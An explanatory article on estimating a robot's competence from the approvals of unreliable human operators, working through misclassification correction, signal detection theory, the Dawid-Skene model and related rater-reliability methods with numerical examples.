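# Estimating a Robot's Competence from the Approvals of Unreliable Human Operators

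## What an approval says about a robot

A robot proposes actions, a human operator approves or rejects each one, and the robot keeps a tally of the verdicts. If operators made no mistakes, the tally would show how competent the robot is, but operators who are tired or have stopped reading the proposals can approve bad actions. Estimating the robot's competence from its approvals therefore requires estimating the operator's reliability too, usually from the same data.

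Robots count approvals because human attention is scarce and operators have to give the approvals anyway, so learning from them adds no work. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) simulates a delivery robot that has to get through doors and over road crossings on a campus. The robot begins by asking a person before each attempt, and asks less as the answers come in. Its level of autonomy changes as it learns. This level is defined by how much human checking the robot's actions receive, and ranges from approval of each action to no checking at all.

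Basich and colleagues define competence through the human's responses, and state outright that it does not measure the robot's underlying abilities. That is a sensible quantity to plan with while someone is there to refuse. For deciding whether that someone can go home it is the wrong one, since an operator who approves everything would make almost any robot look competent. That decision depends on how often the robot is actually right, so the robot's quality and the operator's need separate names:

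- Competence, c, is the share of the robot's proposed actions, in a given kind of situation, that are acceptable.
- The approval rate, a, is the share of proposed actions that the operator approves.
- The correct-approval rate, s, is the probability that the operator approves an acceptable action.
- The false-approval rate, f, is the probability that the operator approves an unacceptable one. The catch rate is the rest, 1 − f.
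- Discrimination, J, is s − f. It is zero for an operator whose verdict does not depend on the action.

An operator's reliability is the pair s and f. Of all these quantities the robot observes only a.

"Acceptable" has to mean something apart from the operator's opinion, or there is no error to estimate. It does when the task is opening a door, because the robot either can open it or can't. It may not for other tasks. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), a study of how people label data for machine learning, treats subjectivity as a source of trouble separate from error.

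### The approval equation

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 proposals and c is 0.80. Then 800 of them are acceptable and 200 are not. The operator approves a share s of the 800 and a share f of the 200. For any c, the same bookkeeping gives

a = c·s + (1 − c)·f

or, after collecting terms, a = f + c·J. So if s and f were known, competence would follow at once: c = (a − f)/J, as long as J is not zero.

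Epidemiologists have used this formula since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, with a diagnostic test in place of the operator and disease in place of acceptable actions. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a survey in East Africa where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that error comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate (the test's f), which was measured in only 32 people without the virus. The correction is of little use when f is poorly measured.

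A robot with only its tally is even worse off. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, point out that the equation has three unknowns and the data provide only one piece of information. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, and c is not identifiable from one operator's approval rate.

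### An approval rate of 97%

A realistic value of a is 0.97. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The following four operators would all produce this value.

| Operator | s | f | c | Share of approved actions that are acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
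| Catches 15% of bad actions | 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Catches 6% of bad actions | 1 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Ignores the action | 0.97 | 0.97 | anything | same as c |

The second line, for instance, is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.97. When s is 1, every rejection is a caught error, so the share of bad actions equals the rejection rate divided by the catch rate. With a rejection rate of 3%, the share of bad actions is 3% at a catch rate of 1, 20% at 0.15, and 50% at 0.06. At a catch rate of 0.03, all of the robot's actions are bad and its approval rate is still 97%.

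The approval rate is an average of s and f, so it must lie between them. If an operator approves good actions at least as often as bad ones, s must be at least 0.97, while f can be anything from 0 to 0.97. A high approval rate therefore shows that such an operator approves nearly all good actions, but not how often they approve bad ones, which is what matters for safety.

More data of the same kind will not help the robot tell which line of the table is correct. It can measure a to within about half a percentage point after 1,000 proposals and a twentieth of a point after 100,000, but all four lines will still fit the data. A robot that treats each approval as a success will grow steadily more certain that c is 0.97, whichever line is correct.

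Lewis and Torgerson note that a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior (a statement of how likely each value is before the data), can still estimate all three unknowns if the prior contains enough real knowledge. They also insist that one must be able to justify the prior, because it may strongly influence the result. Suppose a robot starts with a prior in which every combination of c, s and f between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and it collects approvals at 97% forever. Its average estimate of c is exactly 0.5, because any explanation of the record has an equally good mirror image, with c replaced by 1 − c and the values of s and f swapped. Assuming that operators approve good actions at least as often as bad ones is enough on its own to raise the average to 0.78, with about a 15% chance that c is below one half. Further approvals at the same rate don't change this result.

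A low J makes the corrected estimate less precise even when the robot knows its operator's s and f exactly. Edwards and colleagues give the variance of this estimate as a(1 − a)/(n·J²) for n proposals. At the same approval rate, the operator with J = 0.15 therefore has to judge about 44 times as many proposals as the perfect operator to give the same precision, and the operator with J = 0.06 about 280 times as many.

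By Bayes' rule, a single approval multiplies the odds that the action is acceptable by s/f. That factor is 1.18 for the operator who catches 15% of bad actions, 1.06 for the one who catches 6%, and 1 for the one who ignores the action, whose approval therefore changes nothing. A rejection from either of the first two proves that the action is bad, because they never reject a good one. Nearly all the information is in the rare rejections, so a robot learns little from counting approvals.

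In *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, Raykar and Yu use the same condition, J = 0, to define a "spammer" among paid data labelers as someone whose labels are independent of the truth. They also explain that accuracy is a bad measure of a labeler because it depends on how common each kind of item is. An operator who approves everything is right 97% of the time if the robot's competence is 0.97, but has a J of zero.

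### Sensitivity and criterion

Two operators can have the same low catch rate for different reasons. One can't see that anything is wrong, while the other sees it well enough but wants overwhelming evidence before stopping the robot. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who watch AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory also applies to approvals with little change.

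*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) summarizes the standard account, in which each proposal gives the operator some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Bad actions give more evidence on average than good ones, but the two distributions overlap. The operator rejects any proposal whose evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion, which reflects how ready the operator is to call an action bad. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell good actions from bad, measured as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If a rejection counts as reporting a signal, the theory's hit rate is the catch rate, 1 − f, and its false-alarm rate is 1 − s, the share of good actions that the operator rejects.

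Some numbers help. Give an operator a d′ of 2, which is decent eyesight for the job. With the criterion halfway between the two averages, this person catches 84% of bad actions and rejects 16% of good ones. That many needless stops will annoy everybody, so suppose the operator becomes more reluctant and moves the criterion up by two standard deviations. Now the catch rate is 16% and the false-alarm rate about 0.1%. With c = 0.80 the approval rate is 0.97, and we are back at the second line of the table. The operator's eyesight has not changed at all, yet J has dropped from 0.68 to 0.16. (This is a small qualification to Raykar and Yu, who take the square of J as a measure of inherent discriminatory power. It does not depend on c, as they say, but it does depend on the criterion.)

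In principle, one can tell from the record whether an operator's sensitivity has fallen or their criterion has become more reluctant. According to Skinner and Giesbrecht, lower sensitivity reduces catches and increases false alarms, whereas a more reluctant criterion reduces both. But they add that the method fails when false alarms are already near zero, because they have little room to fall. An operator with a 97% approval rate is in this position. In any case, the robot would need to know which rejections were false alarms.

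### Slips, leniency, lack of skill, inattention

Random error is the mildest way for an operator to be unreliable. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes it from systematic error because it adds variability without consistently pushing the labels one way. If an operator judges perfectly but hits the wrong button 2% of the time, this robot's competence at a = 0.97 is about 0.99. Such slips make a good robot look slightly worse than it is, but they can't explain how a bad robot gets good marks.

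Leniency is the tendency to approve an action whatever its quality. In signal detection theory, it is a criterion set far toward approval. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that the criterion is flexible and that people adjust it to the payoffs of the different outcomes. An operator who gets complaints for every needless stop and hears nothing about bad approvals therefore has good reason to become lenient.

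Lack of skill means a low d′, which is not necessarily the operator's fault. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish overseers who never get the relevant information from those who fail to notice it and those who notice it but misread it. A better camera would fix only the first problem. An operator with a d′ of 0.5 who rejects 2% of good actions catches only 6% of bad ones. At a = 0.97, that implies a competence of 0.75, whereas the third line of the table, with the same f and an s of 1, gave 0.50. A two-point difference in s changes c by a quarter of its range. With operators this poor, a rough guess at s and f is hardly better than no guess.

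An inattentive operator who reads 15% of the proposals, judges those perfectly and approves the rest without reading them also has s = 1 and f = 0.85, the values in the second line of the table. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) identifies careless annotators with MACE, a statistical model of labelling that has a parameter for roughly this kind of attentiveness, the probability that a person gives the true answer.

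Research on labelling often treats inattention as a source of random error. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), for example, attributes random disagreement to momentary inattention or fatigue. This classification is misleading for approvals. An inattentive labeller may pick any label, but an inattentive operator will tend to press "approve", because that lets the work continue. Even if the lapses occur at random, the errors they cause nearly always make the robot look more competent than it is.

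We don't need to know which of these causes is at work to estimate c from today's record, since only s and f enter the equation. The cause matters for tomorrow's record because it affects how s and f might change. Leniency should respond to incentives and lack of skill to training or better information, while inattention may get worse over a shift. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research on sustained watching, reports an old finding that the effect of time depends on the pace of events: sensitivity falls when events are frequent, but the criterion shifts when they are infrequent.

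### Four positions

There are four broad positions on how to get from approvals to competence.

- Agreement between operators is enough: when several people judge the same proposals, the pattern of their agreements and disagreements reveals each one's s and f without an answer key.
- A model is enough, whether it is a learned model of the task that serves as a second judge, or a model of human choice with a rationality coefficient β for how strongly a person's choices follow the difference in value between the options.
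- Feedback alone is never enough, because a careless operator with a poor robot can always produce the same record as a careful operator with a good one.
- Someone has to test the operator directly, by slipping in proposals that the tester knows to be bad (planted errors) and counting how many the operator catches.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether operators' errors are independent and stable. Independence here is conditional on an action's true quality, so once that is known, one operator's error carries no information about another's. The standard method for comparing raters, the Dawid-Skene model, adjusts for each rater's sensitivity and specificity (s and 1 − f). In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) call the model's popularity justified but find that it misses features of real ratings, and they add terms for how hard each item is. If some bad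 proposals are hard to spot, everyone will miss the same ones. Lewis and Torgerson similarly argue that the errors of medical tests can be treated as independent only if the tests rely on different biology. Three operators who watch the same camera feed after the same training course are probably closer to one test run three times than to three independent tests.

Stability means that s and f stay constant while the robot gathers its record, and there is evidence that they may not. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target. When targets were rare, people became far more reluctant to report one (a shift of 1.80 standard deviations), with no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true shift may be smaller. If approvals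 show a similar effect, a robot that improves will make its operators more lenient because they see fewer errors. Then f rises along with c, and both increases raise the approval rate.

The positions also divide over whether the estimate needs evidence from outside the feedback. Those who rely on agreement think a rich enough record is sufficient, provided the errors fit their assumptions. Those who rely on a model add knowledge of the task or of people, which they must defend much as one defends a prior. Sceptics about feedback answer that neither kind of assumption can be verified from the record. Testing the operator avoids part of this dispute, because even a few dozen planted errors give a rough measurement of f, which a 97% approval rate barely constrains.

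## The case for comparing operators with each other

If several operators judge the same proposals without consulting each other, and their mistakes are unrelated, their verdicts can correlate only because they are all responding to the quality of the action. Attentive operators will then tend to reject the same proposals, while a careless operator's few rejections will match other people's only by chance. A robot could therefore identify careless operators even if nobody ever learns which actions were acceptable.

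Simple agreement is a poor way to do this, though. Take a robot with a competence of 0.80 and three operators:

| Operator | s | f | J | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.96 |

C hardly reads the proposals, yet B and C give the same verdict 83.8% of the time, slightly more often than A and B do (83.0%). C also sides with the majority of the three more often than A does (90.4% against 89.6%). Operators who approve almost everything will agree on almost everything, whatever the proposals are. Indices such as kappa correct the agreement between two raters for chance, but Walter (1984), in *Measuring the reliability of clinical data*, points out that they don't give either rater's error rates and that they vary with how common the condition is.

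Another shortcut is to treat the best operator's verdicts as the truth. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, warn that assuming a senior clinician is always right, "at least relative to junior students", biases the estimates of everyone else's error rates. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive the size of the bias. If we take A's verdicts as the truth, their formula gives B a catch rate of 45% instead of the true 55%, because A's mistakes count against B.

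### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard solution comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate individual doctors' error rates when the patient's true state is unknown. According to Walter and Irwig, the data came from five anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

In the Dawid-Skene model, every item has an unobserved true label, and every rater has a confusion matrix. Each row of the matrix corresponds to a true label and lists the probabilities that the rater will give each possible label. For approvals, the matrix is two by two. The row for acceptable actions contains s and 1 − s, and the row for unacceptable actions contains f and 1 − f, so each operator has two unknown parameters. The model assumes that an operator's s is the same for all acceptable actions and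 their f is the same for all unacceptable ones. It also assumes that operators err independently of each other among actions of the same quality.

Now take one proposal and the verdicts of m operators on it. Let p be the probability that an operator would give the verdict they gave if the action were acceptable (s for an approval, 1 − s for a rejection), and let r be the same probability if it were not (f or 1 − f). Because the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

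P(verdicts) = c·p₁·p₂···pₘ + (1 − c)·r₁·r₂···rₘ

The likelihood of the whole record is the product of this quantity over all proposals. The estimates of c, s and f are the values that maximize this likelihood. For the three operators above, the formula predicts the following record.

| A | B | C | Proposals out of 10,000 | Share of these that are acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approves | approves | approves | 7,234 | 0.98 |
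| approves | approves | rejects | 166 | 0.87 |
| approves | rejects | approves | 566 | 0.66 |
| approves | rejects | rejects | 34 | 0.22 |
| rejects | approves | approves | 1,006 | 0.37 |
| rejects | approves | rejects | 94 | 0.08 |
| rejects | rejects | approves | 794 | 0.02 |
| rejects | rejects | rejects | 106 | 0.004 |

The robot has only the counts. If it also had the operators' error rates, it could calculate the last column and use it to judge the actions. In the fifth row, B and C approve and A rejects, so a majority vote would allow the action. But 63% of those actions are bad, since an approval from B or C is weak evidence and a rejection from A is strong evidence. Over the whole record, majority voting gets 10.4% of the actions wrong, while A alone gets 8% wrong.

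Finding the best values is awkward because we need the true labels to calculate error rates by counting, but we need the error rates to calculate the probable labels with Bayes' rule. Expectation maximization (EM), a general method for fitting models with hidden variables, starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations.

- The expectation step computes, for each proposal, the probability q that the action is acceptable, given the current error rates: q = c·p₁·p₂···pₘ / P(verdicts). For the fifth row of the table, at the true values, this is 0.037/(0.037 + 0.063), or 0.37.
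- The maximization step treats each proposal as a fraction q of an acceptable action and a fraction 1 − q of an unacceptable one, and counts. The new c is the average q. An operator's new s is the sum of q over the proposals they approved, divided by the sum of q over all those they judged. The new f is the same ratio with 1 − q in place of q.

Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", and it is slow in this example. Starting from the majority verdicts, the first round puts c at 0.90 and the catch rates of A, B and C at 97%, 91% and 23%. The second round leaves c at 0.90 and lowers the catch rates only to 96%, 87% and 17%, which are all still too high. The true figures are 80%, 55% and 12%. They reproduce all eight counts exactly, so no other values can have a higher likelihood.

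### Why three operators are the minimum

Each operator adds two unknowns and c is one more, so with m operators judging the same actions there are 2m + 1 unknowns. The operators can produce 2ᵐ patterns of verdicts, and because the frequencies of these patterns must sum to one, the record contains 2ᵐ − 1 independent facts. One operator gives 1 fact for 3 unknowns, so a robot with only its tally cannot solve for them. Two operators give 3 facts for 5 unknowns, three give 7 facts for 7 unknowns, and four give 15 facts for 9 unknowns.

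Three operators are also enough in ordinary cases, and the solution needs only arithmetic. The first step is to count how often two operators approve the same proposal. A and B both approve 7,400 of the 10,000. If their verdicts were unrelated, we would expect 0.80 × 0.85 × 10,000, or 6,800, from their approval rates. The excess of 600 is 0.06 of all proposals, and this share is the covariance of their verdicts. The covariance is 0.012 for A and C, and 0.008 for B and C. C's verdicts therefore hardly vary with those of A or B, although C seemed reasonably reliable when we counted agreements.

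Under the model, the covariance of operators i and j equals c(1 − c)·Jᵢ·Jⱼ. The factor c(1 − c) is the variance in the quality of the actions, and each J measures how strongly an operator's verdicts follow it. To isolate A, multiply the two covariances that involve A and divide by the one that does not:

0.06 × 0.012 / 0.008 = 0.09 = c(1 − c)·J²

where J is A's. Its square root is 0.3. The same calculation gives 0.2 for B and 0.04 for C. These three numbers are proportional to the operators' J, so they already rank A over B over C and show that A discriminates seven and a half times as well as C. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) uses this fact to rank any number of raters at once, by finding the single list of numbers whose products best match all the covariances.

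The ranking does not yet give catch rates, because the common factor √(c(1 − c)) is still unknown. Three approval rates and three covariances make only six facts for seven unknowns. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) also observes that statistics on pairs can't solve the problem and that one has to count all eight patterns of verdicts. The seventh fact is the third central moment. It is the average, over all proposals, of the product of three differences, each being one operator's verdict (1 for approval, 0 for rejection) minus that operator's approval rate. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) prove in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* that, in the present notation, this moment equals c(1 − c)(1 − 2c) times the product of the three values of J. Its value here is −0.0036.

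Dividing this by 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.04 cancels every J and leaves

(1 − 2c)/√(c(1 − c)) = −1.5

which only c = 0.8 satisfies. Then √(c(1 − c)) is 0.4, and dividing 0.3, 0.2 and 0.04 by it gives J = 0.75, 0.50 and 0.10. Each operator's f is a − c·J, or 0.20, 0.45 and 0.88, and adding J gives s. All seven unknowns have come out of a record that contains no correct answers at all.

*Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) presents the three-rater solution as a principled way to end an infinite chain of monitors. A supervisor hired to check a careless operator may also be careless, and would then need checking too. Three operators with independent errors can grade each other without a supervisor, which is probably the best thing about the approach.

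### What the answer costs in data

Jaffe and colleagues show that the error in such estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of items, and that even true labels would not improve on that rate. But the error also has a constant factor that depends heavily on who the operators are. With an answer key and 1,000 proposals, the standard error of c in the example would be 0.013. With only A, B and C and no answer key, it is about 0.076, so the robot needs about 36 times as many shared proposals for the same precision. If a second operator as good as A replaces C, the standard error drops to about 0.020. Three decent operators are therefore nearly as good as an answer key, and most of the extra error in the first case comes from relying on C.

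Walter and Irwig give a real example of similar size. Three radiologists independently read chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lung lining. Under the fitted model, an estimated 5.4% of the men, or about 90, had the condition, and the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the cases. Taking the majority opinion as the truth would have given miss rates of 15%, 25% and 16%. Applying the covariance formulas to the eight counts gives the same values as their numerical fit, as expected with seven independent counts and seven unknowns. But the standard errors of the miss rates are 11 to 17 percentage points, compared with half a point or less for the false-positive rates.

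A robot would have the same trouble with f. The precision of a measured catch rate depends on the number of bad actions in the record, and a good robot produces few. If c is 0.97, 1,000 shared proposals contain about 30 bad ones.

Three operators also provide only enough data to fit the model, with none left to check it. Walter and Irwig observe that a fourth gives six more facts than the model needs, enough to test its fit. They recommend three to five observers as a compromise between information and computing effort, though computing effort is a weaker objection to large teams now than it was in 1988. They add that their own results, in which readers 1 and 3 look equally good, could also have arisen if those two readers made the same mistakes.

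### Two operators and two kinds of case

Many robots won't have three people watching. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to use only two, provided that the cases fall into two groups and the disease (for a robot, the bad action) is more common in one group than in the other. Each group gives 3 facts, so there are 6 in total. The method assumes that each operator's s and f are the same in both groups, so there are also 6 unknowns: s and f for each operator and a separate c for each group.

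Suppose the robot is right 90% of the time by day and 60% at night, and only A and B are on duty. A's approval rate falls from 0.875 to 0.65 at night, and B's from 0.90 to 0.75. The falls are 0.225 and 0.15, and each is an operator's J times the change in competence. So A's J is one and a half times B's, which we know before looking at any joint verdicts. (C's rate would have slipped only from 0.97 to 0.94.) The covariance of A and B is 0.03375 by day and 0.09 at night. Dividing each by the product of the two falls cancels both J's and leaves two equations in the two competences:

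- by day, c(1 − c) equals 1.00 times the squared difference between the two competences;
- at night, c(1 − c) equals 2.67 times the same squared difference.

With the day shift as the better one, the solution is 0.9 and 0.6.

Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They used results from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people at a sanatorium in Missouri. With no answer key, they estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Both miss rates were within half a percentage point of those found among 362 patients in the sanatorium study whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had proven. Among those patients, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

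That result is encouraging, but an operator, unlike a Tine test in a school or a sanatorium, is aware of the setting, and at night may look harder or see less. The method also requires bad actions to be rarer in one group than in the other, and because people are reluctant to report rare errors (the low-prevalence effect), that difference would itself make f differ between the groups.

If two operators never reject a good action, a simpler estimate of the share of bad actions is the product of their rejection rates divided by the rate at which both reject. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations from two rounds of trapping in the same way. If each operator approves 97% of proposals and both reject the same 0.6%, then 0.03 × 0.03 / 0.006 = 0.15, so 15% of the actions are bad and each operator catches a fifth of them. A robot relying on the approval rate alone would estimate 3%.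 But even a few needless rejections make the formula overestimate the share of bad actions, because the operators seldom make them on the same action.

### Rubber stamps and mirror images

The count of facts and unknowns holds only if every operator's verdicts depend on the action. If C's don't, C's J is zero, and so are C's covariances with A and B. The third moment is also zero because it contains C's J as a factor. Only the covariance of A and B remains, so the robot is no better off than with two operators. With A and B as before and unlimited data, any competence between 0.67 and 0.92 fits the record. At the low end, A and B never reject a good action, and at the high end they never approve a bad one. The robot still learns that C is useless, but it can't narrow the range for its own competence.

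If every operator rubber-stamps, their approvals have zero covariance. The same happens if the robot is perfect, because c(1 − c) is zero when c is 1 and the operators have no variation in quality to respond to. Even at a competence of 0.99, the covariance of A and B falls from 0.06 to below 0.004. Jaffe and colleagues have to assume that neither kind of item is extremely rare, because their estimates become numerically unstable near that limit. The method therefore works best when the robot is mediocre and the operators are attentive. It works worst when the robot is excellent, which is also when the case for less oversight is strongest.

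The other limit is label swapping. Exchanging "good" and "bad" leaves a single approval rate unchanged, and adding more operators does not remove this ambiguity. If c is 0.2 and every operator's s and f are swapped, all eight frequencies stay the same, so no amount of data can rule out the swapped version. In that version the robot is usually wrong, and A approves 95% of its bad actions and 20% of its good ones. Hui and Walter's closed-form solution has the same ambiguity. In the day-and-night example, the swapped solution has the robot right 10% of the time by day and 40% at night.

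Breaking the tie requires an assumption from outside the record, and the usual one is mild. Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of the raters are better than chance, while Hui and Walter assume this only of the established test. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the Dawid-Skene model to AI systems that judge other systems' outputs, picks whichever orientation agrees better with the majority votes. Assuming that most raters are better than chance seems safe for robot operators. It would be false if most of the team approved bad actions more readily than good ones, as might happen if the robot's failures looked better than its successes. Leniency alone can't make it false, because even C has a J above zero.

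### Better starting points

The likelihood surface has more than one peak, and EM climbs whichever it starts on. For decades the standard practice was to start from majority votes, with no guarantee of reaching the highest peak. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) provides a starting point with a provable guarantee. The method divides the workers at random into three groups and averages the labels within each, so that the groups take the place of A, B and C above. It estimates each group's confusion matrix from the second and third moments of the three averages, then estimates each worker's by comparing that worker with a different group. EM starts from these estimates. If they are accurate enough and there are enough workers and items, a single round of EM reaches the best possible rate of error, up to a logarithmic factor. The method prevents label swapping by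 requiring only that each group be right more often than wrong on average, so individual workers can be arbitrarily inaccurate.

On real data, the gain over a majority-vote start is small. Zhang and colleagues tested both on five collections of paid workers' labels, and the error rates of the inferred labels were close on all of them:

| Task | Majority vote alone | Dawid-Skene from majority votes | Dawid-Skene from spectral start |
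|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 24.1% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| Textual entailment | 10.3% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Document quality | 34.9% | 30.0% | 29.8% |
| Dog breeds | 19.6% | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| Web search relevance | 26.9% | 15.7% | 15.9% |

Using the model at all matters far more. It beats majority voting on every task, and on the birds it more than halves the errors. The bird data are unusually rich, with 39 workers who each labeled all 108 images. *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) reports the usual complaint that practitioners rarely collect more than three to five labels per item, and that with so few, the improvement over a majority vote is too small to impress them. This complaint applies less to a robot estimating its operators' error rates. Recovering labels depends on having more raters per item, but estimates of error rates become more precise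 with more items, even if there are only three operators.

### Actions that are hard to judge

The Dawid-Skene model treats all bad actions as equally easy to catch. A robot arm that swings toward a person and one that grips a cup slightly too hard are the same to it. The GLAD model (short for generative model of labels, abilities and difficulties) drops this assumption. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets it out, a rater with ability α gives the right label to an item of ease β with probability

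1/(1 + exp(−α·β))

All raters perform at about chance on an item with β near zero, and a rater with α near zero does so on every item. On an easy item, small differences in ability matter a good deal.

GLAD has a serious flaw for approvals. It gives each rater one ability for both kinds of item, so it cannot directly describe a rater like C, who is nearly always right about good actions and nearly always wrong about bad ones. If most of the robot's actions are good, C will mostly be right, and GLAD may well estimate C's ability as high. Adding difficulty is an improvement only if s and f stay separate, as they do in some of the models that Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter compare.

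Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, offers another route. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, applies it to AI judges that score texts on a scale. Each text has a hidden quality θ on a continuous scale, and each judge has a discrimination α and a set of thresholds β. With only two ratings there is one threshold, and the probability of an approval becomes

1/(1 + exp(−(α·θ − β)))

A lenient judge has a low β and an undiscerning one has an α near zero, so β and α are much like criterion and sensitivity in signal detection theory. Actions near a judge's threshold are hard for that judge, so the model needs no separate difficulty parameter. This seems a more natural description of an operator than GLAD's. However, competence is no longer simply the share of actions with a hidden label "good". Someone has to decide how high θ must be for an action to count as acceptable, because that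 cutoff can't be determined from the verdicts alone.

### Human and AI raters in 2026

Most recent uses of these models are in AI evaluation, where several language models often grade the same outputs. Ahn's experiments are the most informative here because they compare each judge's estimated reliability with human ratings that the method did not use. Across 14 AI judges, the rank correlation between the estimated trust in a judge and the judge's actual agreement with humans was 0.65 for news summaries, 0.82 for dialogue and 0.66 for translation. Comparing judges with each other therefore identifies the better ones, though with mistakes. These results are weaker evidence that the method would estimate a catch rate accurately, since a ranking can be correct even when every estimate is far off.

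Ahn also took pools of five or seven judges and added up to eight more who rated at random, with only 50 items to learn from. On the news summaries, the plain average's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.54 to 0.44. The Dawid-Skene model's correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.47, while that of Ahn's model stayed between 0.54 and 0.56. Random raters would not harm the Dawid-Skene model if it had unlimited data. But on a five-point scale it has to estimate a 25-cell table for each judge, and with 50 items, 86% of the cells contain fewer than five observations. On all 1,600 summaries, without added random judges, the two models were practically tied, at 0.556 and 0.555. A robot that collects only approvals and rejections mostly avoids this problem, because both models then need just two numbers per operator.

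The same method works on people. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) fits confusion matrices to annotators who say which of two answers from a language model they prefer. It scores each annotator by the average of the matrix's diagonal entries, which are the probabilities of a correct label for each true preference. With two labels this is (1 + J)/2, so someone who approves everything gets 0.5 however competent the robot is, as they should. The paper's claim that the score won't penalize annotators who happened to get many ambiguous comparisons seems too strong, because the model has no term for difficulty.

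Some researchers use the Dawid-Skene model with fewer raters than it needs. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to combine labels from two language models that classified comments in program code. With two raters and one group of items, a range of solutions fit equally well, and the starting point and the prior determine which one is chosen. Here the starting point came from 400 labels by human annotators, and the prior favored accurate raters. This is sensible, but the reliability estimates then depend heavily on those 400 labels and can't count as evidence that agreement alone was sufficient.

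Comparison also requires operators to judge the same actions, and in most workplaces they don't. If operators work in shifts and each proposal gets one verdict, there is nothing to compare. Khetan and colleagues point out that EM started from the majority vote then estimates that every worker is perfect. However, a robot need not send every proposal to three people. A team that handles 20,000 proposals could show a random 5% of them to three operators and get its 1,000 shared verdicts with 2,000 extra judgments. The operators should not know which proposals these are, or the robot will learn how careful they are when they expect a comparison.

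## The case for using a learned model as a second judge

When each proposal gets only one verdict, ordinary EM rates every operator as perfect because the majority vote it starts from is just that one verdict. The first round sets s to 1, f to 0 and c to the approval rate. With these values, Bayes' rule reproduces the verdicts exactly, so further rounds don't change the estimates.

But the robot also has data on what it was doing at the time, such as which door it was at, what load it had and what the camera showed. Two operators may never have judged the same proposal, but they have probably judged similar ones. A predictor, which is a model trained to tell from these features whether an action is acceptable, can pool the verdicts on similar proposals and act as a second judge of each one.

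### Model Bootstrapped EM

Khetan and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm called Model Bootstrapped EM. It keeps the confusion matrices of the Dawid-Skene model but uses the predictor's output in place of the unknown true label. For approvals, it works as follows.

1. Train the predictor on the raw verdicts, as if they were all correct.
2. Use the predictor to sort the same proposals into acceptable and unacceptable. The estimate of c is the share it classifies as acceptable. An operator's estimated s is the share they approved of their "acceptable" proposals, and their estimated f is the share they approved of their "unacceptable" ones.
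3. Compute q, the probability that an action is acceptable given the verdict and the operator. After an approval, q = c·s/(c·s + (1 − c)·f). After a rejection, q = c·(1 − s)/(c·(1 − s) + (1 − c)·(1 − f)).
4. Retrain the predictor with a new loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction). For each proposal, the loss is now q times the penalty that would apply if the action were acceptable, plus 1 − q times the penalty that would apply if it were not.
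5. Go back to step 2. In the experiments, two rounds were enough for most of the benefit.

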